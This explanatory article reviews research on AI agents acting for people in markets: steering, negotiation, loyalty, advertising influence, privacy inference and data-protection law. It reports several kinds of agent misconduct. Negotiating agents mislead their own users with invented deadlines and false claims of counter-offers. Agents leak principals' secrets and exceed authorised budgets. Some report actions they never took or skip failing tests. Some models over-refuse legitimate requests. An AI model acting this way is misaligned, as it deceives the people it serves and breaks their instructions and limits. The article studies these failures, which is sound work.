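Δ = E[p(r) | rich] − E[p(r) | poor]

where *p(r)* is the average price of the five recommendations. If an agent recommends flights averaging $300 to rich users and $200 to poor users who typed the same words, Δ is $100. The table gives the gap when the agent could look up all five traits, averaged over the four aims. Dashes mark combinations where the model too often recommended options that didn't exist.

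| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
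| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to rich users in every domain with usable results. Larger models were no safer, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. The agents could ignore the profile, but most looked up the user's finances in nearly every run. Checking finances did not always lead to steering, since GPT-5-nano did so in 87% of runs and Qwen3.5-9B in 95%, yet their gaps in recommended flight price were $13 and $138 respectively.

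Much of this gap is hard to judge. A rich traveller who says only "Find me a flight" may want a direct flight in a better cabin, and a poor traveller may be glad of a cheap seat. Priyanshu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such recommendations help or hurt, but they do show that the adjustment is uneven. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, an agent with access to personal information recommended flights that cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less. For doctoral programmes, recommendations shifted more for poor users than for rich ones.

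The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were $21 and $20. Each average covers five recommendations, so a $20 gap could mean that one of the five cost $100 more and the cheapest flight was still ranked first. Gemini's gap is too large for that explanation, because it adds up to $1,040 over five recommendations and the most expensive flight available cost only $792 more than the cheapest. The models rarely told rich users that they had weighed price against anything else.

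A price limit worked much better than the word "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the reduction is automatic, because the cheapest flight cost $91 and an agent that keeps to a $200 limit cannot produce a gap above $109.

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models take "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to what the user can afford. Bayes' rule shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent sees from a man's profile that he is rich, and puts the probability that he wants the lowest price at 0.2. If he does want the lowest price, he would write "the cheapest" 90% of the time. If the agent thinks a man who wants comfort would write it only 5% of the time, the request raises the probability to 0.82. But if the agent thinks rich people use the word loosely, and that a man who wants comfort would write it half the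 time, the probability rises only to 0.31 and the agent buys the more comfortable option. "Under $200" is harder to read loosely. If a man who wants comfort would write it only 1% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same, the probability is 0.96. We can't tell from the recommendations alone whether the models reason this way.

In other runs, the agent could not look up the user's traits but could open emails. Each inbox held ten emails, two for each trait, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. In one rich user's inbox, "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned $847,000 in capital gains, while the poor version mentioned wages of $31,400. No model showed a significant gap when only the subject lines were visible. With all ten emails available, the flight gap averaged about a third of what it was when the agent had the full profile.

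Limiting how many emails the agent could open sometimes widened the flight gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was $175 with two emails and $91 with ten. In 97% of the two-email runs, Gemini opened the two financial emails, so it usually had information about the user's wealth and little else.

The effect of hiding a single trait depended on the trait. When the agent could not look up finances, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17, depending on the model. Hiding employment widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models. It also raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month according to the results table, although another passage of the paper gives $151. This was probably because the model gave more weight to the financial information it could still look up.

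The near-zero gap without financial information is weaker evidence for privacy controls than it looks. Each of the 32 users' traits was independent of the others, so once finances were hidden, nothing else the agent could look up distinguished the rich group from the poor group. The gap would have been near zero even if the agent treated users differently by job title. In reality, rich people usually have better jobs and addresses, so hiding a real user's bank balance would still leave those as clues to their wealth.

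Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", but they don't claim that the agents intend anything. They list several limits. The users, emails and options were invented, and each user was either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may exaggerate the effect. The agents handled a single request under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). The researchers didn't try telling the agents not to profile the user.

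A principal can check for this problem by repeating a request with his personal data switched off. If he asked for the cheapest bicycle and the second list of results is cheaper, his profile probably changed the first. If he stated no preference, a difference between the lists shows that the agent used his profile, but he has to decide whether the agent used it well.

### Talking to the agent while it bargains

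Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that agents negotiate better deals when they can consult their principal during the negotiation than when they have only a written description. They also found that consultation gives agents new opportunities to mislead people.

Eight models played seven bargaining games, including selling a bicycle, selling a used car and dividing camping supplies. In half of the 11,200 runs, each agent had a written description of its user's preferences. In the other half, one side's agent had to learn the preferences by asking its user, who was played by GPT-5.6 Terra. This user talked to the agent before the negotiation, answered questions during it and had to approve the deal, but could not see the messages between the two agents.

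Sides whose agent could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average. They gained 12.4% in the bicycle sale and 1.4% in the car sale, but earnings did not change reliably in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. Agents with a user conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one.

They also presented flexible wishes as fixed more often, in 17.4% of runs compared with 2.9%. One user called his preference "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. The bicycle seller's agent misread her when it took "around $200" as a minimum, whereas this agent misrepresented its user even though he had explained his preference explicitly. Bluffing like this is an old bargaining tactic, but here it was almost uncorrelated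 with how much the user earned (0.08), and in a real sale it could drive away a buyer whose offer the principal would have accepted.

In 14.3% of the runs with a user, the agent misled or pressured that user at least once. Most often it misreported the negotiation. One agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. Others falsely claimed to have sent counter-offers, or invented deadlines. GPT-5.6 Sol identified these cases from the transcripts.

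The rate varied widely between models, from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the average is 9.2%. Terra comes from the same family as the model that judged the transcripts, which might have made its rate look lower than it was. The 14.3% has no baseline because the comparison condition had no user to mislead. False claims and invented pressure directed at the other side can occur in both conditions, and their rate rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer negotiations explained about a third of that increase.

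Pan and colleagues gave some agents a passive user, who answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", to separate the effect of the user's answers from the effect of his presence. The gain in earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured this user in 8.6% of runs. One told him that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for closing the deal. When the user gave real answers before the negotiation and was passive afterwards, earnings rose by 7.0%, and agents misled or pressured him at about the same rate, 8.8%.

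Pan and colleagues don't explain why the agents misled people. The agents gained nothing measurable from it, so it looks more like a failure to keep two conversations consistent than a strategy. Every report to the user is also another chance to get something wrong. The main comparison changed two things at once, because agents with a user also had to ask for information that the others found in their instructions. The users were simulated, and real people might notice more or push back harder.

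A user in this position has only his agent's account of the negotiation. If the agent reports that the seller's final offer is $170, the user can detect an error only by reading the seller's message.

### Forgetting whose side it is on

An agent that talks to both its principal and a counterparty must also keep track of which is which. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that language models have learned to help whoever they are talking to, which is wrong when that person is the counterparty. In their example, a woman asks $15,000 for her car, will accept $12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him. He then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent agrees and adds that she seems "pretty motivated".

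Li and Shi built a test called PrincipalBench from 75 situations of this kind. In some, the agent can reveal a secret outright, hint at it, or write it into a document such as a sales listing. In others, the agent can give way under pressure or expose confidential information about a third party. The rest check that the agent still helps its principal, for example by summarising her notes when she asks, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

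Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of runs, sometimes by leaking secrets and sometimes by refusing requests. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54%, 71% and 75% of runs, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests. GLM-4.6 was in between, at 46%. The three that refused most leaked secrets in 3% of runs, compared with 12% for the nine. When Li and Shi tested most of the models on situations written later, the lower-failure group's leak rate rose to 18%.

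Telling the agent to be loyal had mixed results. Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven rules, such as to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims of urgency are negotiating tactics, and never to offer exactly the principal's private limit. In one set of runs, the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it made no significant difference across the nine better models. Models that already refused too often performed worse with the prompt.

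The prompt also caused some agents to mistake the principal for the counterparty. In a separate test, an agent following the rules wrongly refused its own principal in 9 of 12 cases. Labelling each message to show whether the agent was talking to its principal or a third party reduced this to 3 of 12. The wrong refusals came largely from confusion about who was asking, which a market platform could prevent by labelling messages reliably.

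Li and Shi tried prompts, several kinds of training and more data, but none of these made a model both discreet and helpful. Each either moved the model towards one kind of failure or did nothing. Their conclusion that the trade-off is structural seems premature, because the training experiments covered only a few methods and used small models with 8 billion parameters. The counterparties were also language models, and skilled human bargainers might extract more. Li has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works at Pine AI, a company whose agent handles phone disputes for customers.

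If an agent leaks its principal's limit, the leak may show up in the other side's offers. If a seller's private minimum is $12,000 and a buyer who had been offering $10,500 suddenly offers exactly $12,000, the seller's agent may have revealed the minimum.

### Shadow principals

An agent may also serve people its principal never chose. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platform providers and advertisers "shadow principals" when a system reflects their objectives alongside the user's. They argue that this leaves users less informed and with less control. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law, the law about people who act for others, lacks adequate tools to deal with shadow principals. She would adapt that law to AI agents instead of abandoning it.

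A developer can influence an agent through training, a platform through hidden instructions or the order of search results, and an advertiser by paying either of them. A small influence is hard to see. Suppose an agent scores each bicycle by

value to the buyer + λ × commission to the platform

where λ is the weight it gives the platform's interest. One bicycle would leave the buyer $50 better off and earns no commission. Another would leave him $45 better off and earns the platform $15. With λ = 0, the agent picks the first. With λ = 0.5, the second wins by 52.5 to 50. The buyer loses $5 and gets a perfectly reasonable bicycle. If the second bicycle were worth only $20 to him, the same λ would not change the choice. A small λ therefore affects only close decisions, and it becomes visible only when the same sellers win too many of them.

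The commercial pressure already exists. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-generated search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier experiment with 23 leading models. When the operator's instructions gently favoured sponsored products, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. This bias is far larger than the one in the bicycle example, and a traveller who saw both prices would spot it at once.

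*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added four short messages that a user might send to resist the steering. The most effective message, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models, and to zero for OpenAI's. It presumably works because the table puts the cheaper flight next to the sponsored one. This helps only users who still read the recommendations, not those who have told the agent to book the flight for them.

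Advertisers may also reach agents through the agents' tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertisements to agents over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test, without real shoppers or advertisers, to study the questions a shopping agent asks. For example, an agent promoting a light racing bicycle could ask a buyer how much he cares about the bicycle's weight but never ask about his back. His answers would all be true, but the resulting profile would still favour the racing bicycle. He could notice the omission only by thinking of the missing question himself.

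Developers can also influence how an agent acts for non-commercial reasons. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonest behaviour and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Most people would probably agree with that decision, but a seller whose agent got her a lower price as a result had no say in it.

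### Limits that get lost on the way

An agent with no competing loyalties can still exceed its authority by losing track of a limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models act as buyers and sellers of real consumer products to study what goes wrong when agents can close deals. Some of the failures were budget violations, in which a buyer's agent agreed to pay more than its user had authorised.

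An agent can exceed its principal's limit even when it understands what the limit means. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent has a limit of $180. It bargains the seller down to $175, and she then offers delivery for $20. The agent decides that avoiding the trouble of collecting the bicycle is worth $20, and commits its principal to $195. Each decision is sensible on its own, but the agent never compared the total with the limit. A program that refuses any payment above $180 would stop the purchase, whereas a sentence in the agent's instructions works only if the agent applies it at the right moment.

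User reports suggest that such lapses are common in delegated work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded failures that only showed a lack of ability, such as failing to solve a programming problem. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The table lists five categories that matter for a purchase, with invented examples.

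| Failure | Share of reported failures | What it might look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | The agent pays $195 despite a limit of $180 |
| Departing from the expected plan | 11.5% | It pays a deposit before the viewing that the buyer had asked for |
| Reporting actions it didn't take | 10.3% | It says it asked about the frame, but it never did |
| Going beyond the task | 7.5% | It buys a helmet as well |
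| Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% | It accepts a sale with no right of return |

The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. In one case, a user counted 64 apologies and 294 attempts by the agent to stop itself. Some agents also followed the wording of a task but missed its purpose. One agent was asked to make failing software tests pass and marked them to be skipped.

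These are shares of the failures people post about, mostly in programming, so they are weak evidence of how often shopping agents fail. The language model that classified the posts was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. Over the 18 months of posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while wasted time and money and tasks abandoned early made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that people then gave them longer tasks.

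They also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. After reading short scenarios, participants recognised many more. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that relies on complaints to find out how its agent fails would miss many of these failures.

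Participants tended to expect the types of failure they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). These included bypassing security controls, taking serious steps without permission and falsely reporting what the agent had done. Too many questions annoy a user straight away, but nothing in the conversation shows that an agent skipped a question. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and they were rating short scenarios, so the ratings measure expectations more than actual detection.

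People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. This may be partly a selection effect, since people can't report failures they didn't notice.

### Worse deals that principals didn't notice

Anthropic's office market offers some evidence about actual detection, because participants in the two mixed runs didn't know that some of them had the weaker Haiku model instead of Opus.

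People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus asked $60 for one of these items, a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, although these averages cover different items. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues also found that model size affects how well agents negotiate.

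The participants' opinions hardly reflected these differences. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked them lower, a split that chance could easily produce. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, also too small a difference to distinguish from chance. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

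The rankings are an imperfect test of whether people noticed. Participants ranked everything an agent had bought and sold in a run, so someone could reasonably prefer Haiku's results because it found a nicer lamp. With only 28 people, the comparison could also have missed a moderate ability to tell good bargaining from bad. But the participants had an advantage over ordinary customers, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs.

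## What an agent may infer about the people it acts for

People who can't tell whether their agent got them a good deal are even less likely to notice what it has concluded about them. An agent that reads someone's email to book a trip may work out their income, religion and health, whether or not it needs this information for the booking. Some of these conclusions would help the agent serve them, but others could hurt them, especially if a seller found out.

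### What ordinary text gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from what people write. Earlier privacy research had mostly looked at whether models repeat personal details from their training data. Inference is harder to prevent because the inferred fact may appear nowhere in the text. For example, a reader may guess the religion of someone who writes that he has to collect a bicycle before sundown on Friday. Models could make such inferences on a scale that nobody had reached before, and neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training did much to prevent them.

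Agents now store much more than a few messages. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites one group that recovered private information from an agent's memory by querying it and another that examined how skills learned on earlier tasks can retain sensitive details.

An agent can also reveal private facts about its user in the messages it sends for them. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested this with ten invented users. Each agent had 27 everyday statements about its user, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, Muslim faith or a low income. It then answered a routine message about lodging, transport, meals or a meeting. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, guessed the user's private attributes from the reply. The researchers left out cases where the task required acting on the attribute, and they subtracted the share of correct guesses when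 the agent lacked the three records from the share when it had them.

| Model | Named the attribute, ordinary prompt | First guess correct, ordinary prompt | Named the attribute, privacy prompt | First guess correct, privacy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
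| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt told agents to include only what the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated explicit mentions by three of the models and barely affected how well they did their tasks, but the guesses were often still correct. Most of the clues came from favours the agent volunteered, such as asking a hotel for a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medication.

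The wording of such a request greatly affects what an agent can infer from it. Suppose one guest in 20 has diabetes, and 60% of those guests ask for a fridge, compared with 15% of everyone else. A request for a fridge then raises the probability that the guest has diabetes from 0.05 to 0.17. If 30% of guests with diabetes ask for a fridge for medication, and only 1% of other guests do, specifying medication raises the probability to 0.61, even though the guest gets the same fridge.

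Removing the names of conditions from the agent's records hardly helped. In one variant, a tax record no longer mentioned diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. Under the privacy prompt, the first guess was correct in 20.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases, compared with 21.0% when most of the records named the condition.

These rates are higher than a single message to a hotel clerk would produce, because Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case, counted a leak if any one of them gave the attribute away, and told the guesser to look for private facts. But a seller's agent could also look for private facts in every message it receives, at almost no cost.

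### Contextual integrity

Most of this research relies on a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. A flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared. A patient expects her doctor to describe her illness to a specialist but not to her employer. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it may be shared.

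Priyanshu and colleagues apply the theory of contextual integrity to an email about a retirement account. They argue that an agent breaches contextual integrity if it uses the email to choose a flight, even when the user ends up better off.

| Parameter | The email arrives | The agent uses it to choose a flight | The agent tells an airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The pension provider | The user's inbox | The user's agent |
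| Recipient | The user | The agent and the company that runs it | The airline |
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
| Type | His pension balance | An estimate of what he can afford | The same estimate |
| Terms | To help him manage his savings | Whatever he had in mind when he connected his inbox | None that he agreed to |

If an agent finds evidence of a man's savings in his email, telling the airline is clearly improper. Using that evidence to choose his flight is harder to judge. A man who books his own flight can consider his savings without violating his own privacy, and the same might be true of an agent that stands in for him. But if he connected his inbox only so that the agent could find the time of his meeting, he did not agree to let it assess his wealth.

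The answer therefore depends on terms that people seldom state, and social norms for such agents have had little time to form. Contextual integrity identifies what the agent needs to know, but it can't supply a norm where none exists. If the user has asked for the cheapest flight, the agent needs no theory of privacy, because the instruction already rules out a more expensive flight.

Agents may also pick up bad norms from each other. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. In a market, an agent would learn what is normal from parties that may profit from its disclosures.

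### The case for an assistant that notices

A good human assistant draws private inferences about her employer all the time. If he comes back exhausted from early flights, she stops booking them. If she learns that his mother is ill, she keeps his weekends free without making him explain. People value assistants for this. An agent that refused to infer anything would have to question its principal constantly or follow his words literally.

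Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked eighteen regular ChatGPT users how they felt about such inferences. The participants let a program analyse their chat histories and show them what a language model could conclude from them. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the program added those it rated most sensitive from the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in total, and their average comfort was about 4.0 out of 5. They reported more curiosity than distress, and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

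Fourteen of the 18 were nevertheless uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. An agent might therefore avoid some of the discomfort by telling its principal what it has inferred and from what.

Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but they saw little use in the system having 23 of those. Some inferences were wrong because the model attributed information to the wrong person. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. A shopping agent could easily make the same mistake when someone buys a gift.

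The participants used chatbots often and had volunteered their histories, so other people may be less comfortable. Monteiro and colleagues also found that comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference. Participants' comfort averaged 3.75 when the user was the company that runs the chatbot, 2.58 when it was advertisers and 2.34 when it was outside services that would act on the inference.

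An agent can do four different things with an inference. Suppose it reads a message from a physiotherapist and concludes that its principal has a bad back.

- It has drawn the inference. This is hard to prevent once the model has read the message, and does little harm by itself.
- It may use the inference, for example by ranking upright bicycles above racing ones. That could help him, unless he wanted a racing bicycle anyway.
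- It may store the inference. A year later his back may have recovered while the agent still steers him away from racing bicycles, and anyone who gets into its memory can read about his health.
- It may disclose the inference to a seller, which he can't undo.

The human assistant's defence covers drawing and using inferences much better than it covers disclosing them. But using an inference is hard to separate from disclosing it, since an agent that asks a hotel for a medication fridge does both.

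### Data-protection law

In the European Union, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that this includes opinions and assessments, so the GDPR will normally cover an agent's conclusions about a named person, even if they are wrong.

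Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal these things only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. A public commission published much of this information online. The court held that Article 9 covered the name of a person's partner, because a reader can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

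That reasoning could apply to much ordinary shopping, since a grocery order can reveal a religion and a cushion can suggest a bad back. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the court held that orders for medicines are health data even when the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for somebody else. It is still unclear how far the principle extends to data that an agent *could* use for a sensitive inference but doesn't. Article 9 does not list wealth, so the law treats the inference behind the expensive flights as ordinary personal data.

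Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made without human involvement, including those based on a profile, if the decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same issue could arise when a seller's agent relies on another company's estimate of a buyer.

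Under Article 21 of the GDPR, in the section *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*, people can also object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

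How these rules apply to a person's own shopping agent appears to be untested. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities would probably cover someone who runs an agent on their own computer to read their own email, but not a company that runs the agent for them. Paying $100 too much for a flight is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but ending up with the wrong health insurance might. A court would also have to decide whether someone is "subject to" a decision that they asked their agent to make.

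California's privacy act gives consumers the right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) confirmed that this includes inferences the business generated internally. According to WilmerHale (2022), the right covers an inference only if the business derived it from personal information and uses it to create a profile of the consumer. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets about how it made the inference (Loeb & Loeb, 2022). If a shop's software has labelled a bicycle buyer "affluent and in a hurry", he could therefore learn of the label but perhaps not the formula behind it. Because he has to request this information, he may not receive it until after he has bought the bicycle.

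The EU's AI Act prohibits some inferences and some uses of them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety purposes. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to deduce attributes like religion or sexual orientation. Agents may not manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The biometric ban would not cover an agent that deduced a shopper's religion from his grocery orders. An agent that recognised that its user was deep in debt and pushed him into a ruinous loan might well break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

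The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that data-protection law gives people too little control over inferences, and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". The right would cover inferences that are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. Before relying on such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. The person could then challenge the inference. A company that wanted to use a customer's pension emails to set insurance terms would probably struggle to explain why the emails are an acceptable basis. The proposal is not law, and it would protect people less in ordinary shopping, where each decision is small.

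### Loyalty and confidence

A human agent owes her principal more than data-protection law requires. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American case law, requires her to act loyally for his benefit and follow his lawful instructions. She may not use or pass on his confidential information for her own purposes or a third party's. These duties do not stop her from drawing conclusions about him.

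Suppose a travel agent knows that a client is rich. If she books him an expensive flight to earn a higher commission, she is disloyal. If she tells the airline what he can afford in return for a favour, she also breaches his confidence. But if he asked for the cheapest flight and she books a better one because she thinks he would enjoy it, she is disobedient, even though she has kept his secrets and meant well. Priyanshu and colleagues found steering in agents' responses to requests for the cheapest flight. This looks most like disobedience, because nobody paid the agents to recommend anything.

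Probably none of these duties bind software. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot be a legal agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also doubt that language models can be true agents, because agency requires both sides' consent. They note that legal scholars have often argued for treating an agent's failures as product defects. A customer might then recover damages for a harmful purchase, but it is less clear that he would have a claim if a company profits from what he confided and he can't show a loss.

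A court could avoid this problem by treating the company behind the software as the customer's agent. Companies can be agents, and many already act as brokers or trustees. The company would probably deny this relationship in its terms of service, and courts would have to decide how much weight to give that denial.

### When the seller draws the inference

A person who connects his inbox to his agent has at least invited it into his affairs, but he hasn't invited the seller, whose interest in what he can afford usually conflicts with his. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies that offer pricing tools or advice to explain how they use personal data. Its first findings, from January 2025, described how retailers could set individual prices using signals such as location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in a shopping cart. The companies had worked with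 at least 250 clients. The commission's staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information, so the findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often shops use them to charge people different prices.

Shopping agents will change these signals. An agent has no mouse movements worth studying, but if it repeatedly adds a listing to a cart to hold it, its user may look desperate. Its messages may also reveal more than browsing did. If the bicycle buyer's agent tells the seller that the buyer starts a new job on Monday and has no car, the seller has a good reason not to lower the price.

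New York began enforcing its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge by retailers. With some exceptions, a business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must state next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. EU law similarly requires online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. Neither law bans personalised pricing, though legislators in several other American states proposed bans in 2025.

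Whoever writes a notice of this kind assumes that a person will read it. If an agent compares 200 listings and buys one, its principal may never see the page with the notice. An agent that serves him well would pass the notice on, or check the price again without identifying him to see whether it changes.

Rules on disclosing personalised prices also don't apply when a buyer's own agent steers him to more expensive flights because he is rich, since no seller has personalised a price.

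### Keeping agents within the norms

Developers have their own rules, but these cover only part of the problem. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, it said it was steering the model away from proactively remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asked it to. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help businesses with unauthorised data collection or illegal discrimination against users. Because the first rule concerns storage and the second illegal acts, neither clearly covers an agent that reads an email about a user's pension and uses it to rank flights.

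A rule also works only if the model follows it while doing another task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could state a privacy norm but broke it when carrying out a task. *CI-Work* (2026), which tested agents in office settings, reports that larger models and longer reasoning do not resolve the conflict between privacy and usefulness.

In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab and colleagues tried making the agent plan its disclosures before it acts. The method has five stages:

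1. The agent rates how sensitive the requested information is.
2. It plans the task using as little information as possible, noting where each item came from and why someone originally shared it.
3. It simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know.
4. It checks each flow against the norms of the setting it came from.
5. It decides whether to carry out the plan, block it or consult the user, and may revise the plan first.

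The test consisted of 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Every sensitive fact came with a hidden list of the people allowed to know it. An agent without the method handled 68% to 90% of individual tasks without a leak, depending on the model. Small failure rates add up over a sequence, so an agent that succeeds on 89.5% of tasks would complete six independent tasks without a leak only about 51% of the time, close to the 52.9% observed for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

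| Model | Sequences without a leak, plain agent | Sequences without a leak, with the method | No leak and every task fully done, plain agent | No leak and every task fully done, with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
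| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
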